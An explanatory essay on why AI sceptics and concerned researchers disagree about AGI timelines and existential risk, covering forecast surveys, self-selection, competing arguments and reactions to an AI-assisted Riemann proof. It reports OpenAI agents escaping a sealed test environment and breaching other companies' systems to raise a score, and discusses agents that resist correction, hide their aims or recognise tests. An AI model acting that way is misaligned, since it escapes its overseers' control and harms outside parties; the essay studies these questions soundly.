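# Sceptical and alarmed AI researchers, and self-selection among people who forecast AI

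## What is the dispute, and why does it matter who makes the forecasts?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all intellectual work as well as skilled people. AI researchers disagree about when anyone will build it and whether it would pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects or control. The public often hears their views as numbers, such as a year by which AGI has an even chance of existing or a percentage for catastrophe. Many of the people who make these forecasts began because they already cared about AI. Their forecasts may still be right, but a reader who cannot check them directly has reason to ask who made them and who chose not to make any.

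### The date and the danger

People often argue about when AGI will arrive and how dangerous it will be as if these were one question. In August 2025 OpenAI released its model GPT-5, which many users found disappointing, and some officials in Washington treated the disappointment as settling both matters. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the "notion of imminent AGI" had been "harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* quotes his remark and draws on interviews with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety. One of them, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, answered that the case for worry "isn't about imminence".

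Russell had drawn this distinction years earlier. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he and Allan Dafoe pointed out that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* expressly declined to predict when superintelligence, or AI that far outperforms people at most cognitive tasks, would arrive. Another AI scientist, Andrew Ng, had likened the worry to fretting about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replied in IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* that if an asteroid were due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because the time to begin depends on how long the preparation takes. The comparison shows that a distant date does not rule out danger, but it assumes that the danger is already known to exist, which many sceptics doubt in the case of AI.

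A single figure can combine answers to both questions. Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, puts the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). For AI to cause that, very powerful systems must arrive within ten years and then go wrong. Someone who gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the decade, and a 20% chance of killing everyone within the decade if it does, puts the overall risk at 10%. Someone who is certain that AGI will arrive in the decade, but gives it only a 10% chance of killing everyone in that time, reaches the same figure while disagreeing on both questions.

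Hubinger thinks AGI could come soon and is dangerous. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, also accepts an early date but is not alarmed. He declared in September 2026 that AGI had already arrived with OpenAI's model Astra (Roytburg, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, 2026). Yet he has called the "doomer narrative" "extremely hurtful" on a podcast (Tom's Hardware, *Jensen Huang claims that 'god AI' is a myth*), and he thinks an all-powerful "god AI" is very far off. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used to look like an equally good example of someone who expected AGI soon without alarm. In his June 2025 blog post *The Gentle Singularity*, he expected the transition to feel "impressive but manageable", though he added that the safety issues still needed solving. A year later, after OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test, he said that developers might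 have to pace AI so that society could adapt (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, is alarmed about AI but doubts the early dates that others forecast for AGI. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, he argued that AGI is not extremely likely within ten years, and complained that people trying to reduce existential risk put too much effort into plans that help only if it arrives that soon. His earlier essay, *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, urged work that would save humanity if AGI took 20 or 50 years. He objects to other people's confidence that AGI is near, but does not claim to know that it is far away.

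Yann LeCun, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, is the best-known advocate of the view that AGI is distant and fear of it overblown. He said in May 2026 that present methods would not reach human-level AI "for quite a while", and he called talk of extinction "extremely destructive" as well as wrong, according to Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026). LeCun tells people to ignore the heads of AI companies because they have products to sell. The same caution applies to him, because he is executive chairman of AMI Labs, a company built on the premise that today's models reason poorly.

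### Names for the two sides

"Sceptic" is therefore ambiguous. It can mean someone who thinks AGI is distant, or someone who thinks existential risk from AI is very unlikely or a poor priority. Huang fits only the second description.

The usual words for the other side have a different fault, which is that opponents chose them. In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, gave its annual Luddite Award for hostility to technology to "alarmists touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse", who had won 27% of a public vote. ITIF (2016) named Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking among them but conceded that neither was personally a Luddite. Russell and Tegmark (2015), in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, had already objected to the nomination on the grounds that thousands of AI researchers had endorsed the agenda under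 attack and that its purpose was to let AI research continue safely.

"Doomer" has since replaced "alarmist". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that political action committees backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump apply it to the whole AI safety community. Obsolete notes that the people it describes mostly prefer to be called advocates of AI safety. The word is also vague. *Some reasons to not say Doomer* recounts how its writer had taken it to mean someone who puts the chance of catastrophe above about 80%, but heard several other definitions from people at a party. The essay suggests "AI concerned" for people who think the outcome could be bad enough to worry about. A concerned researcher, in this sense, is someone who thinks existential risk from AI is large enough to deserve urgent action. The term covers both Hubinger and Benson-Tilsen without implying that they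 are right or wrong.

### A short history

AI researchers have been optimistic about dates since the field began. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of its founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Two years later Marvin Minsky predicted that most of the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be solved within a generation. LeCun has such forecasts in mind when he says that AI researchers have long been over-optimistic. There were also early worries about AI. Russell and Tegmark count Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, pioneers of computing and of control theory, among those who saw that superhuman machines could be a problem for humanity.

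Experts had grown cautious about AI by the end of the twentieth century, according to the futurist Ray Kurzweil. In 1999 he forecast human-level AI by 2029. He recalls in *Ray Kurzweil: 2022-2025 Updates* that several hundred specialists met at Stanford in 2000 to discuss the idea, and that about 80% of them agreed AGI would come but thought it would take a hundred years. This is his own account, and it makes him look good. His 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* brought the 2029 date to a wide audience (Fortune, 2026).

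Organised concern about AI developed in the 2000s around small institutes, including MIRI in California and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. It became much more visible in 2014, when Bostrom published *Superintelligence* and Hawking, Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark publicly warned that superintelligent systems might outsmart financial markets and "out-manipulate" human leaders (quoted in Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*). In 2015, research on making AI beneficial received $10 million from Musk and $15 million from the Leverhulme Foundation.

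Two public statements in 2023 brought the argument to people who had never heard of it. An open letter in March called for a pause in training the most powerful systems and asked whether humanity should build minds that might replace it. In May, hundreds of prominent signatories endorsed a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. Later demands were more specific. Fortune (2025) reported that a letter of October 2025 asked the leading laboratories to stop pursuing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support. In July 2026, the laboratories' own staff signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee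 Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatories, and Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, noted that they included senior executives.

As of December 2026, the AI under dispute is much more capable than the AI of 2023. Systems work as autonomous agents and do much of the work of building their successors. Anthropic produces 80% of its code with its tool Claude Code, and a Chinese model, Kimi K3, has designed a chip to run a small model built on its own architecture, as Willison (2026) recorded in August. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a sealed environment, got onto the internet and breached the systems of at least two other companies to improve their score on a cybersecurity test, as Axios reported. The *International AI Safety Report* for 2026 nonetheless judged that the systems available at the time could not cause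 humanity to lose control.

### What the numbers express

Insiders use "p(doom)" to mean a person's best guess at the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gathers some examples. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, says 99.99%. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has said 10% to 25%. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate for his work on neural networks, has said 10% to 20%, but he also says that anybody who offers such a figure is "really just making a wild guess". LeCun says only that the event is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. These people are not all estimating the same thing, because "doom" means extinction to some and the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control to others.

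A probability of AI catastrophe expresses how strongly somebody believes it will happen. A weather forecaster's probabilities can be checked by collecting all the days on which she gave rain a 10% chance and seeing whether it rained on about one in ten. Forecasts of AI catastrophe can't be checked this way because there is no such collection of cases. A 10% forecast is compatible with the catastrophe happening or not happening, and after an extinction nobody would be alive to check it. People also interpret the figure differently. Axios observes that inside a laboratory 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, while a passenger who heard the same odds from Boeing's head of safety would take them as a reason not to board.

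An AI timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive, given as a probability distribution over years. People usually summarise it with the median, the date with half the probability before it and half after. In late October 2026, the pooled median for the first "general AI system" was November 2030 on Metaculus, a website where anyone may enter forecasts, based on about 1,900 participants. A headline saying "AGI in 2030" would leave out the uncertainty in that forecast. The middle half of the probability ran from March 2028 to October 2036, which left a one-in-four chance that the system would take more than another ten years.

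The date also depends heavily on the definition. Metaculus settles each question by written conditions called resolution criteria, which for the "general" system include robotic skill as well as tests of conversation, knowledge and programming. A sister question about a "weakly general" system, which needs no robot, had a median forecast of September 2027, three years earlier. Huang could announce in September 2026 that AGI had arrived while Metaculus forecasters still expected it in 2030, with neither being mistaken by their own definition.

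Waiting to see when AGI arrives won't settle much either. Its arrival in 2034 would not prove a median forecast of 2030 wrong, because a median leaves half the probability for later years. Forecasters also revise their dates before events can test them. The AI Futures Project is a small group whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid and dangerous progress. According to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid 2028 in three months. (This is the point at which an AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work, which is a lower bar than AGI.) The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's dates slightly earlier again, but most of the concerned people whom Obsolete interviewed after GPT-5 had moved theirs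 slightly later. Over a longer period, forecasts have moved earlier. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, recalled in Obsolete that people long expected AGI to be many decades away and now mostly expect it within a few years to 20 years.

### Who supplies the forecasts

Events have not yet shown which of these forecasts is right, so their credibility depends largely on who made them. Most of the evidence comes from four kinds of source.

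Surveys put the same questions to a large number of AI researchers. They are vulnerable to non-response bias, the error that arises when those who answer differ from those who do not. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) invited 99,516 authors of recent papers. Of these, 7,595 opened the questionnaire, a response rate of 7.6%, and the final analysis included 4,260 sets of answers. Anyone may join an open forecasting platform such as Metaculus without an invitation. The site pools participants' probabilities and later scores them.

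Superforecasters are generalists whom researchers identify by their past accuracy, mostly on short-range questions about politics and economics. The term comes from forecasting tournaments that the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped run in the 2010s. In a recruited panel, researchers choose whom to invite, though anyone invited can refuse. Panels often combine superforecasters with domain experts, who are included for their knowledge of the subject and not for a forecasting record, so the same person can appear in more than one kind of source.

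Self-selection occurs when people decide for themselves whether to join a group or answer a question. It can skew restaurant reviews, because diners who loved or hated a meal are more likely to write one than the many who found it ordinary. Forecasts of AI may be skewed in a similar way if people who already expect AGI soon, or fear it, are the most likely to spend their free time forecasting it.

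The people forecasters talk to can also influence their forecasts. Abram Demski, who argued the case for early AGI against Benson-Tilsen, admits in their exchange that his views depend a good deal on whom he has talked to last. His median for superintelligence is decades away after he talks with Benson-Tilsen, but less than ten years away after he talks with Kokotajlo. A poll that reached only one of their circles could report a very different date depending on which one it was.

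## What do sceptics and concerned researchers each argue?

A person's social circle may explain why she expects AGI by 2030, but it cannot show that she is wrong. Whether she is wrong depends on the arguments. Each side has several, and someone can accept one without accepting the rest. For instance, LeCun thinks present methods will not produce AGI, while other sceptics leave that open and argue that society would absorb even very capable AI slowly.

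### Present methods lack something essential

LeCun's case concerns large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, which learn mainly by predicting text.

1. Human-level intelligence requires a model of the physical world, with which a person or machine can foresee what an action will do.
2. A system that learns by predicting text does not acquire such a model, however large it grows.
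3. Nobody yet knows how to build the missing part, so AGI must wait for new research.

LeCun told a conference in July 2026 that he had left Meta to build "world models" because he considers language models a dead end (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). Another sceptic, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, thinks neural networks are unreliable outside the range of their training data. He has long wanted to combine them with symbolic systems, which apply explicit rules as a calculator does. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute argued in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021) that researchers keep mistaking success at a narrow task for a first step towards general intelligence.

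Concerned researchers can agree that human-like intelligence requires understanding the physical world and still worry. A system that can't drive a car may be able to break into computers or do scientific research, and AGI, defined as the ability to do most intellectual work, doesn't require driving.

The claim about text prediction may be true of systems that only predict text, but the leading companies now also train their models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and connect them to other software. LeCun has new evidence that a model's size is not all that matters. In October 2026 he and Randall Balestriero reported that a small model with good training data formed a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size (Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, describes the study). But if a small model can hold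 what language models lack, adding it to them may cost little once somebody works out how.

The need for new research is therefore weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. The timing of discoveries is hard to predict, and LeCun's own company aims to make this one. If it succeeds, people who accept his argument will have a reason to expect AGI sooner.

### AI is a normal technology

A sceptic can have no doubts about language models and still expect slow change. The best-known argument for this view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan compared AI's scale to that of the industrial revolution and said of himself and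 Kapoor, "We're not AI skeptics." But they doubt that the danger of losing control of AI calls for drastic measures, which makes them sceptics about existential risk.

1. AI changes society when people use it, which happens some time after a laboratory invents it.
2. Invention, product development, adoption and wider diffusion each have their own speed limits, and a better model does not remove the later ones.
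3. The large economic and social effects will therefore take decades.
4. People and organisations can keep control throughout, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

Narayanan's slides for a World Bank event, *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate the stages with programming. Language models are the invention, and an AI code editor is the product. Some individuals then adopt the editor to make simple apps, and much later society may adapt to software tailored to each user. A reviewer for the law journal Jotwell gives a legal example, in which a company turns a new model into a research tool and must then persuade many law firms to adopt it.

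The speed limits on AI progress come partly from the need to learn in real conditions. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra restates this point using self-driving cars and travel-booking agents. Developers have to let these systems fail in the real world and wait for the resulting data, and customers may not want to be test subjects in the meantime.

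The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of the essay's claims, including slow diffusion and strict speed limits. Revenue gives the critics some support. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had combined annualised revenue of $30.4 billion by the end of 2025, nearly five times the figure a year earlier, according to the research group Epoch AI. Sales on that scale show that customers adopted AI quickly, but they don't measure whether firms have reorganised their work around it. That reorganisation took decades with electricity, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to be slow with AI too.

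The premise about control matters more for existential risk. Narayanan and Kapoor expect much of human work to become supervising AI, with people limiting what systems can do regardless of their aims. The AI Futures Project says such control is not enough without alignment, which means giving a system the aims its makers intend. Much depends on whether AI can become so capable that its supervisors no longer understand what they are approving. Narayanan and Kapoor call the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent. If they are wrong, ordinary supervision looks much less safe.

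The argument about speed also has a gap, because a company can use its new model for AI research at once, even though hospitals and law firms may take years to adopt it. Narayanan now explicitly allows for this. In 2025 he and Kapoor rejected "fast takeoff", a rapid jump to far superhuman AI. In his July 2026 talk he said that their framework holds unless and until some discontinuity occurs, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. He said he takes this possibility seriously but is not very worried about it.

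A stronger or weaker model does little to test the rest of the thesis. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned that readers who had moved towards their view because GPT-5's release was disappointing might not have understood that view. By the same reasoning, an impressive release should not lead anyone to reject it.

### Talk of extinction distracts from present harms

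Some critics object to the debate itself.

1. AI already harms people, for example when faulty software denies them a benefit or a job.
2. The public and legislators have limited attention, and talk of extinction uses it up.
3. The case for extinction is too weak to justify that cost.

Amber Sinha, an editor at Tech Policy Press, complained in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* (2026) that safety concerns had "completely hijacked" discussion of AI that September, as they had about once a year since the pause letter of 2023. Sinha thinks that words such as "superintelligence" misdirect public concern and derail policy, and that utopian hype does the same. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that heads of AI companies terrify the public and damage their own industry when they warn of extinction.

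In survey experiments published in 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether worry about existential risk displaces worry about immediate harms. People who read about existential risk became more worried about it but no less worried about immediate harms. The experiments measured public opinion, though, and a legislature with limited time may behave differently.

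The complaint that extinction risk is a distraction depends mostly on the claim that the case for extinction is weak. Someone who puts the risk at zero will think any time spent on it is too much, but someone who puts it at 10% will not regard that time as a distraction. Sceptics therefore need some other argument to show that the risk is small.

### Catastrophe requires too many speculative steps

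One candidate is the length of the path from capable AI to disaster.

1. For AI to destroy humanity, somebody must build a very capable system, it must acquire harmful aims, it must gain enough power to act on them, and everyone must fail to stop it.
2. Each event is uncertain, so the chance of all of them together is much lower than the chance of any one.
3. Nobody has the data or the tested theory needed to estimate these chances.

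With an even chance at each of the four steps, the combined probability is about 6%. Concerned researchers have done this kind of calculation too. In a 2021 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided the route to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gave them probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, each assuming the earlier steps had happened. Multiplied together, these give about 5%. Carlsmith considered that a disturbingly high chance of human control ending, and he later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

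Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, calls the method's known weakness the multiple-stage fallacy. People list many steps, hesitate to call any of them nearly certain, and forget that later steps become more likely once the earlier ones have occurred. For example, an AI that has already deceived its makers and copied itself to outside computers is more likely to gain power. There may also be more than one route to disaster. Three independent routes with a 5% chance each give a combined risk of about 14%.

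A July 2024 essay listed in Narayanan and Kapoor's *at a glance* argues that estimates of existential risk are too unreliable to guide policy, because putting a number on speculation makes it look like measurement. This objection about evidence does not depend on multiplication. It is as good a reason to distrust a figure near zero as to distrust Yampolskiy's 99.99%, so it supports admitting ignorance about the risk more than it supports LeCun's confidence. For governments that don't know the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, meaning the capacity to withstand many kinds of shock.

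### Developers cannot reliably instil or verify goals

On the other side, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, worry about how developers make AI systems.

1. Developers do not write a modern system's goals into it. They reward the behaviour they want and adjust the system until it produces more of it.
2. Many different goals would produce the same good behaviour in training, and no test can yet tell them apart reliably.
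3. An agent can achieve almost any goal better if it stays switched on and gains resources.
4. A sufficiently capable agent may therefore resist people who try to correct it.

A pupil who wants to learn and a pupil who wants only good marks may hand in identical homework, and the teacher can tell them apart when one of them gets a chance to cheat. AI developers have a harder version of this problem because a capable system may recognise when someone is testing it.

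Researchers use the term instrumental convergence for the tendency of AI systems to preserve themselves and pursue resources. A system could have a reason to avoid being switched off even if it doesn't fear death or want power, because it can't finish its task once it is off. Many experts are unconvinced. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found two clusters of opinion among 111 respondents. Those who expected AI to remain a tool without drives of its own also tended to think that people could always switch it off.

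In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment to raise their score. The incident shows how the two sides can accept the same facts and disagree about their meaning. LeCun told Forlini that the agents had done "exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the episode was entirely preventable because the fault lay with leaky, badly designed containment. He may well be right about the containment. But a large part of what concerned researchers fear is that AI will do what it was asked by means that nobody wanted, and better containment would not change what the agents were trying to do. However, chasing a test score is very different from having a lasting plan to escape human control, and the incident does not show that the agents had one.

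Hinton and Bengio have proposed different remedies. In June 2025 Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. In August 2025 Hinton suggested that developers might have to give AI something like a mother's instinct towards her baby, because he doubted that people could dominate a more intelligent system. Bengio's approach, if it worked, would avoid instrumental convergence because the AI would have no goals to pursue, whereas Hinton's depends on instilling a goal reliably, which nobody yet knows how to do. In October 2026 Forlini reported that LeCun, unlike Hinton and Bengio, was not deeply concerned.

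### Superhuman AI would kill everyone

In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, draw a much stronger conclusion from similar premises.

1. Unless governments stop them, companies will build AI that outperforms people at almost every mental task.
2. Present methods will give that AI aims its makers did not intend.
3. Very few such aims are best served by keeping people alive, because people use matter and energy that the AI could use for something else.
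4. The AI would win a conflict with humanity, and humanity would get no second attempt.

The claim is conditional on present methods and understanding, and the book does not say when superhuman AI will arrive. Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution to show how training can miss its target. Natural selection favoured ancestors who sought energy-rich food, but it produced people who enjoy sweeteners with no calories.

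Many concerned researchers do not fully agree with Yudkowsky and Soares. Today's models learned from an enormous amount of human writing and usually do what people ask, which suggests that training at least partly gives them the intended aims. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a system's good behaviour when it has few options is weak evidence of how it would behave with many. Neither side can test this directly until a system has those options.

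The premise about unintended aims also requires those aims to be more than slightly wrong. An AI that cared about people only slightly might still leave them alone, since a planet is a small share of the resources available to a spacefaring civilisation. Yudkowsky and Soares think present methods are unlikely to produce even slight care of the right kind. This disagreement accounts for much of the difference between their near-certainty and Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25%.

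As for a second attempt, a gradual rise in capability would give developers many smaller failures to learn from, and the July break-out could be one of them. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that lessons from systems too weak to take over may not apply to the first system strong enough to do so. The speed of progress therefore matters, because a slower rise allows more time to find out whether the lessons still apply.

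### Automated research could compress the available time

The AI Futures Project expects the rise to be fast. Its scenario *AI 2027* describes a company that automates first its programming and then its research. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, similarly wrote in his newsletter in May (Import AI, 2026) that people might soon build a system smart enough to develop its own successor.

1. AI will soon be able to do most of the work of AI research.
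2. This will speed up progress by more than the remaining bottlenecks slow it down.
3. Each generation of AI will build the next one faster still.
4. Years of progress could then take months, leaving too little time to solve the problem of goals.

The statistician I. J. Good described such an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) says that almost every discussion of AI safety in San Francisco now centres on it, but he doubts that it is the right thing to discuss.

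Evidence of automation grew in 2026. In September, Anthropic published a chart of how far AI had automated the company's work. Narayanan responded with a note that distinguished handing tasks to AI from automating them, automating tasks from automating a whole process, and automating a process from speeding up progress. He saw further gaps before self-improvement and an intelligence explosion. Anthropic's figure for the highest level of automation was still zero.

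Narayanan's main precedent is software engineering, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but release software only moderately faster. It is unclear how much users have gained. He expects people to keep doing the work that connects tasks, which is essential but hard to specify. He also warns that researchers who consult similar models may develop similar ideas, so that the field learns less even though each researcher produces more.

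The work that people still do limits how much AI can speed up a project. If AI does a share *a* of the project *k* times faster, people do the rest at the old pace, and the steps follow one another, the whole project goes 1/((1 − *a*) + *a*/*k*) times as fast. If AI does 90% of the work a hundred times faster, the project speeds up only about ninefold. That is far from an explosion, but it would still fit ten years of research into about thirteen months. A human bottleneck can therefore prevent runaway growth and still leave reason to worry about time.

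In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, 2026), AI researcher Nathan Lambert disputes the idea that each generation of AI will speed up the next. He agrees that large and destabilising changes are coming within a few years, but argues that a runaway process needs a closed loop, gains that grow with each round, and no loss of efficiency along the way. He expects friction to break all of these conditions and progress to look more like a straight line than an exponential curve.

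Narayanan comes closest to the concerned side on full automation. He regards the human bottleneck as a safeguard because it gives people many points at which to check what AI is doing, and he thinks a closed loop of self-improvement could remove it. He therefore considers such a loop a better target for regulation than superintelligence or how much computing power a company uses. OpenAI had just written that fully autonomous self-improvement was not happening and should not go ahead until people could do it safely. Narayanan still denies that self-improvement would necessarily lead to superintelligence, because he thinks the remaining bottlenecks lie outside the laboratory.

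### When the same progress means different things

A forecaster can expect AGI to arrive late without expecting slow progress on benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. Epoch AI illustrates this with Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the automation company Mechanize, who could agree about next year's scores and still disagree by decades about AGI. Lifland, whose median for AGI was around 2031 when the two compared views, treats rising scores as fairly good evidence that AGI is approaching. Erdil, who has argued publicly that AGI is several decades away, considers them much weaker evidence.

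Results on RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine learning problems, illustrate the disagreement. A score of 1 matches human experts, and the best AI reached 1.13 by the end of 2025. Someone who agrees with Lifland can take this as a sign that AI is learning to do AI research, but someone who agrees with Erdil can cite Epoch AI's point that the problems are tidy and give quick feedback, while real research involves millions of lines of code and many tasks at once.

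Benchmark results alone are unlikely to settle this disagreement. In a survey that asked people to forecast AI progress during 2025, those who expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Evidence from real jobs would better distinguish the two views. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks models are becoming more impressive at the rate predicted by people who expect such machines soon, but more useful at the rate predicted by people who expect them later. AI companies' revenue growth fits poorly with his claim about usefulness.

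### Reactions to the Riemann proof

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers and the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Forecasters on Metaculus had expected a solution around 2035.

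Yudkowsky saw the news as a warning sign that people had named in advance. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his argument that the methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI. He compared the news to a private company announcing that it had a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is below weapons grade but comes from a process that might enrich it further.

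Marcus (2026) was also impressed but did not change his view. *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but stresses that a brilliant mathematician guided Claude for months. Alpöge and Claude also relied on Lean and on a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics, and medicine and business have nothing comparable. Marcus likened the proof to the 1997 chess victory of IBM's Deep Blue, which led to little outside chess.

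Some of Marcus's details need correcting. He gave the length of the proof as 250,000 pages, a figure that Alpöge later called a joke. The actual length is about 60,000 pages, according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). Marcus had also heard of no new techniques in the proof, but Alpöge described new ideas in his announcement and credited Claude with a step that astonished him. Alpöge wrote that he had steered the work to the right setting and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Human guidance was therefore essential, but Claude did more than carry out instructions.

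Marcus and Yudkowsky both think AI advances fastest where a computer can check the answer, and Marcus points out that he predicted this in 2024. They disagree about how much of the world can be checked this way. AI research is only partly checkable. A program can measure whether a change makes a model faster or raises its score, but it can't easily assess whether a research direction is worth a year's work or whether the resulting model is safe.

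LeCun did not revise his view either. Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, had taken the proof as a sign that superintelligence was arriving, and LeCun joked in reply that an AI that still cannot drive is an odd kind of superintelligence. Imperatrice (2026), in *« La superintelligence est en train d'arriver »*, adds that Wang nevertheless urged people not to hand control of society to AI. Like Yudkowsky, Wang sees the proof as a sign of what is coming, but he believes people can still choose how it turns out.

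In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine* (2026), Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who is deeply worried about AI, accused sceptics of moving the goalposts. He had said in September 2025 that he would bet on AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis. Within a week of the proof, a colleague told him that AI still lacked creativity because it had never posed a question as good as Riemann's. The accusation does not fit LeCun, who had used driving as an example for years, or Marcus, who made his prediction in 2024. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede do propose a new standard, under which a proof must give people understanding. Their standard concerns the purpose of mathematics. A system is no less capable when nobody can follow its reasoning, and it is harder to supervise.

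The proof bears most directly on the disputed claim that systems built around language models lack something essential. It makes that claim hard to maintain for mathematics, but it does not undermine LeCun's version, which is about the physical world. The proof also strengthens the case that AI can do original research when it can check its results. Reports of automation inside the companies are relevant to whether AI can do such research, and to whether human bottlenecks will slow progress.

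Neither development is much evidence of how quickly hospitals or law firms will change, so Narayanan and Kapoor have no reason to give up their account of diffusion. The dispute over goals is also unresolved, because developers can't check a system's aims the way Lean checks a proof. Lean could confirm Alpöge's proof without anyone having to trust Claude, because the validity of a step doesn't depend on the aims of the system that wrote it.

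## Why has evidence not brought the two sides together?

Marcus and Yudkowsky both took the Riemann proof seriously, and each kept the opinion he already held. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people can forecast better, has twice tested whether other people who disagreed would move closer if they spent months on each other's arguments with money at stake. Both times a wide gap remained. Another possible explanation is that sceptics have never come across the arguments for concern. Severin Field's 2025 survey of AI experts bears on this.

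### A tournament with prizes for persuasion

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and covered threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, including 32 in AI. Ezra Karger, an economist who ran the tournament with Philip Tetlock and others, described it in *#200*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

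At first everyone made forecasts alone. Superforecasters and experts then joined separate teams, where they could revise their forecasts after discussion. Next the organisers merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. Finally, each team saw other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. Participants also had to write down their reasons, and in total they wrote more than five million words.

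Forecasts about 2100 are difficult to reward, because nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction. The organisers set money aside to reward accuracy on shorter-term questions in 2024 and 2030, and paid cash prizes to people whose teammates voted their comments the most useful. For the long-range questions, they asked participants for their own probabilities and for predictions of what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and rewarded only the second. The main results below are the participants' own probabilities, which were not rewarded.

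"Extinction" meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive, and "catastrophe" meant more than 10% of humanity dying within five years. AI specialists supplied the expert figures for AI, and nuclear specialists supplied the one for nuclear war. The median forecasts for 2100 were as follows.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI causes a catastrophe | 12% | 2% |
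| Nuclear war causes extinction | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Natural causes, such as an asteroid, lead to extinction | 0.004% | about 0.004% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |

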